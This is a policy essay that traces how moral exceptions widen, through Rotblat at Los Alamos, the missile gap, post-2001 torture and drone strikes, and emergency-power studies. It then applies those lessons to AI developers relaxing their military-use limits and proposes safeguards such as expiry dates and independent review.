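Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos because he feared that Hitler would get one first and wanted the Allies to be able to deter him. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that in March 1944 General Leslie Groves, the project's director, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was dismayed at this betrayal of an ally that was losing thousands of soldiers a day in the war against Germany. He stayed for some months because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut (quoted in Underwood 2009, *Joseph Rotblat*). Towards the end of the year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project long before, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

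According to Holdren, in *Retrospective*, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Many others had joined for the same reason, and he asked them why they stayed. Most often they told him they were curious whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. These were the scientists with a social conscience. Rotblat thought most of their colleagues were content to let other people decide how to use the work.

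Rotblat could not make his case to any of them before he left. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving, so the official story was that he left because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Rotblat wrote his account forty years later, knowing how events had turned out, and he admits that he might do the same again in a similar situation. But the dates don't depend on his memory. The United States bombed Hiroshima about nine months after scientists on the project learned that Germany had made little progress, and it has had nuclear weapons ever since. The colleagues who mentioned Japan had a new reason, which needed its own justification. An organisation that already has the staff, the money and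 a nearly finished weapon has little incentive to ask for that justification.

### The missile gap

Soviet advances in missiles and space flight from the summer of 1957 convinced many Americans that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental missiles. In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy blamed the Eisenhower administration for this "missile gap". In the Department of Defense's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a veteran recalls that newspapers credited the Soviets with hundreds of operational launchers while the United States had none.

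American intelligence analysts knew far less than this. In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, from around the start of 1960, they advised planners to assume that Soviet units had their first few missiles by January 1, but reported that an exhaustive re-examination had "failed to establish" important facts about Soviet production. Better evidence came soon afterwards, partly from the CORONA reconnaissance satellites, which began operating in August 1960, according to the National Security Archive.

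In September 1961, US intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers that could fire missiles at the United States, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The US Air Force's head of intelligence dissented and put the number at about 50. The agencies added that Soviet propaganda had carefully cultivated an image of strength. The CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a symposium programme, says these estimates told Kennedy that the missile gap "was a myth". The United States continued its build-up anyway, and by 1967 it had about 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

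Unlike in the other three cases, nobody overrode a moral prohibition in this one. It matters because a mistake about how near a danger was helped to justify a large arms programme, which continued after the mistake was corrected. The fear did have some basis. Analysts later expected the Soviets to have 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964, according to another estimate published by the State Department. People who warned of a growing Soviet force were right that it would grow but wrong about when.

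### Torture and targeted killing after 2001

The political theorists Jones and Parrish point out in *Drones and Dirty Hands* that Walzer's story about bombs hidden in apartment buildings became a common theme in public debate after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The story assumes that officials have the right man, that he knows where the bombs are, and that pain will make him tell the truth in time. Real officials seldom know these things.

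The abuse of prisoners went well beyond the ticking-bomb scenario. A review in Dissent links the public debate to the "Torture Memos", in which government lawyers set out what interrogators could do, and to the abuse of prisoners at American military prisons such as Abu Ghraib in Iraq. People still disagree about how far the memos led to the abuse, but a soldier who humiliates prisoners in a crowded jail is not trying to find a bomb before it goes off. President Obama banned the CIA's harsh methods in January 2009, more than seven years after the September 11 attacks.

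Stephen de Wijze defended a policy of targeted killing of suspected terrorists as a case of dirty hands, justified in some circumstances but still a wrong that stains the people who order it. He wanted governments to use it with great reluctance and as rarely as possible. By 2014, according to Jones and Parrish, the United States had authorised more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, outside recognised war zones. They cite credible estimates that up to a quarter of the dead were not combatants, and that over 90% were low-ranking fighters. The CIA also carried out "signature strikes" on unidentified people whose behaviour fitted a pattern.

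Jones and Parrish argue that dirty hands is the wrong idea for such a programme, because it describes an emergency that nobody could plan for, in which a leader has to break a moral rule. A policy for situations that officials expect to recur needs ordinary rules, either those of war or the stricter ones that bind the police. They point out that de Wijze's criteria for dirty hands would also cover a police officer who shoots a terrorist driving a truck full of explosives at a crowd, though nobody thinks that officer has done wrong.

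Walzer warned that "we must resist the routinization of emergency", and held that leaders must judge the danger afresh at each moment of a war. Yet he also proposed looser rules for places such as the Yemeni desert, where there is neither a war nor a working police force. He would let governments kill active terrorists there who were not about to attack, provided they were as sure as possible of the target and of sparing bystanders. Jones and Parrish reply that this would let terrorists bring something close to war wherever they go. It is hard to say when this emergency ends, because nobody defined its end at the start.

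### How an exception widens

Officials can widen an exception by redefining a word in the rule, which lets them say that they are still obeying it. In 1943 Sir Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, answered complaints about the bombing by saying that "the whole of an industrial city is in itself a military target". In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department confined physical "torture" to pain as severe as that of serious injury, such as organ failure. In a later memo, which Jones and Parrish quote, the department held that someone could pose an "imminent" threat without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. A record of planning attacks was enough.

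Officials can then cite precedent instead of giving a reason. Overy reports that when the American secretary of war demanded an investigation of the Dresden raid, a senior air commander told him that it represented "no change of policy". The British official historians took a similar line in 1961. They were answering the charge that the raid was an aberration, and Biddle agrees that it resembled other attacks of that winter. But the resemblance shows only that the raids were either all justified or all unjustified. Walzer writes that Britain's policy was the crucial precedent for the fire-bombing of Tokyo and the atomic attacks that followed.

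An organisation that grew to meet an emergency gives its members reasons to keep it going. Walzer thinks Britain used its bombers partly because it had them, and that Harris sometimes sounds in his memoirs like a bureaucrat defending his office. At Los Alamos, scientists had to finish the bomb to satisfy their curiosity, and their careers depended on it.

Self-interest also affects how people judge the danger, often without their being dishonest. The US Air Force, which operated the country's land-based intercontinental missiles, had the highest official estimate of the Soviet missile force. Kennedy benefited from the alleged missile gap as a candidate. Jones and Parrish note that drone strikes spare a government the risk of sending troops and the controversy of putting suspects on trial, which makes killing attractive as a first resort.

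Competition between suppliers can also widen exceptions, though the four cases don't show this because governments controlled the measures in all of them. A customer who wants no limits has to bargain as long as every supplier insists on some. Once one supplier gives way, the customer can treat that supplier's terms as normal, and the others must accept them or lose the work. The next negotiation starts from those looser terms. Limits can disappear this way without anyone claiming that the danger has grown.

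### Logical and empirical slopes

A warning that one exception will lead to others can mean either that consistency would require allowing similar exceptions or that people will in practice make more of them, and these two claims need different evidence.

According to the logical slippery slope argument, the reason for one exception also covers others that nobody wants, so anyone who accepts the first must, to be consistent, accept the rest or point to a relevant difference. Coady's argument that a licence for states would extend to insurgents and corporations has this form. Primoratz answers it by looking for a difference that would exclude corporations. If the worry is only that no sharp boundary separates acceptable from unacceptable cases, a rule can still draw one. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour works even though driving at 51 is barely more dangerous.

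The empirical slippery slope argument is about what people will do. Even if there is an excellent reason to distinguish two cases, officials under pressure may ignore it. To assess the argument, we need to compare how likely the bad outcome is with and without the exception. Suppose an exception could lead to a terrible policy in four steps, each with a 70% chance of following from the one before. The chance of reaching the end is then 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If there was a 20% chance of the terrible policy anyway, the exception adds only about four percentage points. That may still be too much if the policy is bad enough, but it is much less than people who make this argument suggest.

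The strongest objection to the ticking-bomb argument is empirical. One can consistently approve of torture in Walzer's story and condemn what happened at Abu Ghraib. Shue eventually opposed torture without exception, largely because he doubted that real governments would limit it to cases like Walzer's.

### What studies of emergency powers have found

About nine in ten modern constitutions let the government declare a state of emergency, which usually gives the executive extra powers. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if the risk in an ordinary year were 4%, it would rise to 7%, and most emergencies would still not lead to erosion. The crises themselves may also explain part of the link, since a country with riots or a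 collapsing economy is more likely both to declare an emergency and to lose its democracy.

Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to violate the constitution. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional if a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, which is the opposite of what one would hope. This is an association, so countries with such a requirement may differ in other ways. Leaders who expect the chamber to refuse may also declare an emergency without asking for its approval.

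The pattern changed during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies. Better rule of law and more permissive emergency provisions both went with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour. The link with rule of law is puzzling, and one explanation could be that countries with strong legal systems have more precise rules to break. *This Time is Different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022), an earlier study of the first wave, found that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to curtail media freedom, and that many treated executive decrees as a substitute for declaring an emergency.

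The claim that exceptions widen depends most on how long their effects last. *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) measured how quickly countries regained their earlier protection of civil liberties after 850 emergencies. A fair share did so very rapidly, but others took a long time or may never have returned in practice. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency, which suggests that other kinds of exception are also harder to reverse when they are broad.

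### Exceptions that ended and limits that held

Indira Gandhi's government declared an emergency in India in 1975 and had the constitution amended to limit the courts' power to review such declarations. Voters removed her in 1977, and Parliament later reversed the amendment. But the Israel Democracy Institute writes that Narendra Modi's government has not hesitated to use formal emergency powers, particularly in states the opposition governs.

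Sometimes an abuse leads to a stricter rule. The bombing of Dresden served as a precedent for Tokyo and Hiroshima, but Overy writes that by 1977 it had become a major benchmark for lawyers who thought the bombing of cities unlawful. That year, governments agreed on the additional protocols to the Geneva Conventions, which limit bombardment to identifiable military targets.

Other limits held under great pressure. Britain had stocks of poison gas throughout the Second World War and did not use them on the battlefield, even though it was bombing cities. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although several have built large arsenals. Even a small use of either weapon would be an unmistakable violation. The British bombing directives lacked this advantage, because an air force can move its targets from a factory to the surrounding district, and then to the city centre, without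 any one step looking like a new policy.

These examples count against the view that every exception leads to ruin. They fit the weaker claim that an exception is most likely to spread when its boundary is vague, few people can see what is happening, and nobody has to reapprove it.

### How well the analogy fits AI developers

Most of the developers' changes since January 2024 have allowed more military work, but that alone is weak evidence of a slippery slope. The changes could be separate responses to the same events, such as the war in Ukraine and Chinese progress in AI. The table shows how far each mechanism is visible.

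| Mechanism | Sign of it among AI developers | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Redefinition | OpenAI moved from ruling out the direction of autonomous weapons to requiring "appropriate" human authorisation | Strong, since both wordings are public and less than five months apart |
| Precedent | Meta and Google loosened their rules after OpenAI had | Weak, since both gave other reasons |
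| Institutions that outlive their purpose | Military contracts, prototypes and staff with security clearances | Too early to tell, since the large contracts date from 2025 |
| A competitor's concession | The Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI on the day it turned Anthropic out, and at least seven more companies followed | Strong, though the Pentagon had set the standard before OpenAI accepted it |
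| Self-interest | Contracts worth up to $200 million each | Moderate, since developers also had sincere reasons, and Anthropic gave up revenue |

The Pentagon's demand that contracts allow any lawful use resembles the drone programme more than the bombing of Germany. Such a contract is a standing policy, because it covers uses that neither side has thought of, in peacetime as well as in war. Jones and Parrish's objection to de Wijze therefore applies to any developer that defends the contract as a case of dirty hands. The developer could still defend it as ordinary defence work, but it cannot call each use a tragic exception when it has agreed to them all in advance.

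The strongest form of the geopolitical argument also comes close to redefining "imminent". On that view, a danger is near if the last chance to prevent it will soon pass, even if the harm is years away. Justice Department officials stretched the word in a similar way so that they could kill someone before he had a specific plan. Both changes have a real reason, since it may be too late to act once the attack or the decisive lead is obvious. But the new meaning no longer requires the evidence that used to settle the question, such as troops on a border or a known plot. Something else has to replace that evidence, and a forecast that its author can keep revising is a poor substitute.

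The appeal to competition faces a logical slippery slope problem. If worry about rivals justified Google in dropping its ban on weapons, it would also justify dropping any other limit that slows the company down, including one on domestic surveillance. Amodei's rule that democracies should not become like autocracies gives a reason to treat these limits differently, at least for domestic uses. Google's 2025 announcement contained no comparable rule beyond a promise to respect international law and human rights.

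The missile gap is the closest parallel to claims about Chinese AI. In both cases people had to judge a rival's hidden progress, and some of the loudest warnings came from those who would gain if others believed them. The comparison does not show that today's fears are exaggerated. Independent testers have found that Chinese models are a few months behind the best American ones, while nobody could measure the gap in missiles in 1958. The parallel is that the effect of a few months' lead on the balance of power is as uncertain now as Soviet missile production was then.

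The analogy is weakest on how serious the wrong is and on secrecy. Bomber Command killed hundreds of thousands of people, while a developer that loosens a commitment breaks a promise and makes it more likely that others will do harm. Developers' published rules are also easier to compare than secret directives, and some of the people who left over them could say why. Turner published a long account of his reasons, whereas Rotblat had to pretend that he was leaving for his wife's sake. This openness shrinks as the work moves onto classified networks, where staff may be no freer to speak than Rotblat was.

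Developers don't always loosen their limits. OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms within days of signing its contract, after public criticism, and Google withdrew from the drone-swarm contest. Anthropic kept its two limits despite serious consequences. But the Pentagon replaced Anthropic, so one company's firmness may not stop standards from falling at the others.

### Safeguards set beforehand

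A company can decide in calm conditions when an exception may begin, when it ends and who checks. Developers have done little of this.

Written thresholds seem to affect behaviour. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that constitutional rules influence when governments declare emergencies, and that even governments that came to power in a military coup appear to be subject to them. But the Justice Department's treatment of "imminent" shows that a threshold does little to restrain people who can define its terms. A developer that ties its exception to an outside measurement, such as CAISI's estimate of the American lead, should therefore set the number before it wants the exception. The airmen, scientists and officials in the four cases had no such figure, so each could find a new reason when the old one no longer applied.

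One argument against writing exceptions down is that people treat a listed exception as an option. The Covid results give this some support, since more permissive emergency provisions went with more unlawful behaviour. But a rule with no exceptions may be abandoned at the first hard case. Google's ban on weapons had none, and the company deleted it when it might instead have allowed, say, the defence of a country under attack. A narrow written exception is probably safer than a long list of permissions or an absolute rule that nobody expects to keep.

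Expiry dates force people to justify a measure again, but their effect depends on how hard it is to renew. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents of both parties renewed it every year for more than four decades, because a president can do so by issuing a notice. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk after 2001, needed a new law each time. Congress extended it repeatedly, then narrowed it, and let it lapse in 2020. A developer that could renew its own exception with a blog post could do so as easily as a president renews an emergency. The expiry date would be a stronger limit if renewal needed the agreement of the developer's staff or an independent board, and the old rule returned automatically without it.

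Stricter procedures also give people a reason to avoid them. During the pandemic, governments that found it awkward to declare an emergency could rule by decree instead. A company could similarly call a weapons project research, or let a partner do the work. A limit should therefore cover what the system does, regardless of who sells it or what it is called.

Outside review can catch some of this. Rainey and Giubilini's *Return to Status Quo Ante* proposes an emergency power committee for pandemics, to make sure that government action aims at restoring normal politics. It argues that a state may suspend its norms only to protect them, so it needs a strategy from the start for bringing them back. The same reasoning would apply to a company that says it must set aside a principle to save the democratic values behind it. The company's committee would need members who own no shares in the company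 and are cleared to see classified work, and staff would need permission to talk to it. Rotblat's colleagues might have argued more about Germany's failure if he had been free to tell them why he was leaving.

A developer can repeal any rule it makes only for itself, as Google did with its list. It could reduce the risk of repeal by putting the expiry date and the committee's role into a contract with its employees or with an independent body that could sue. The company could still break the contract if it believed the danger was great enough, but it would know that a court could order it to pay.
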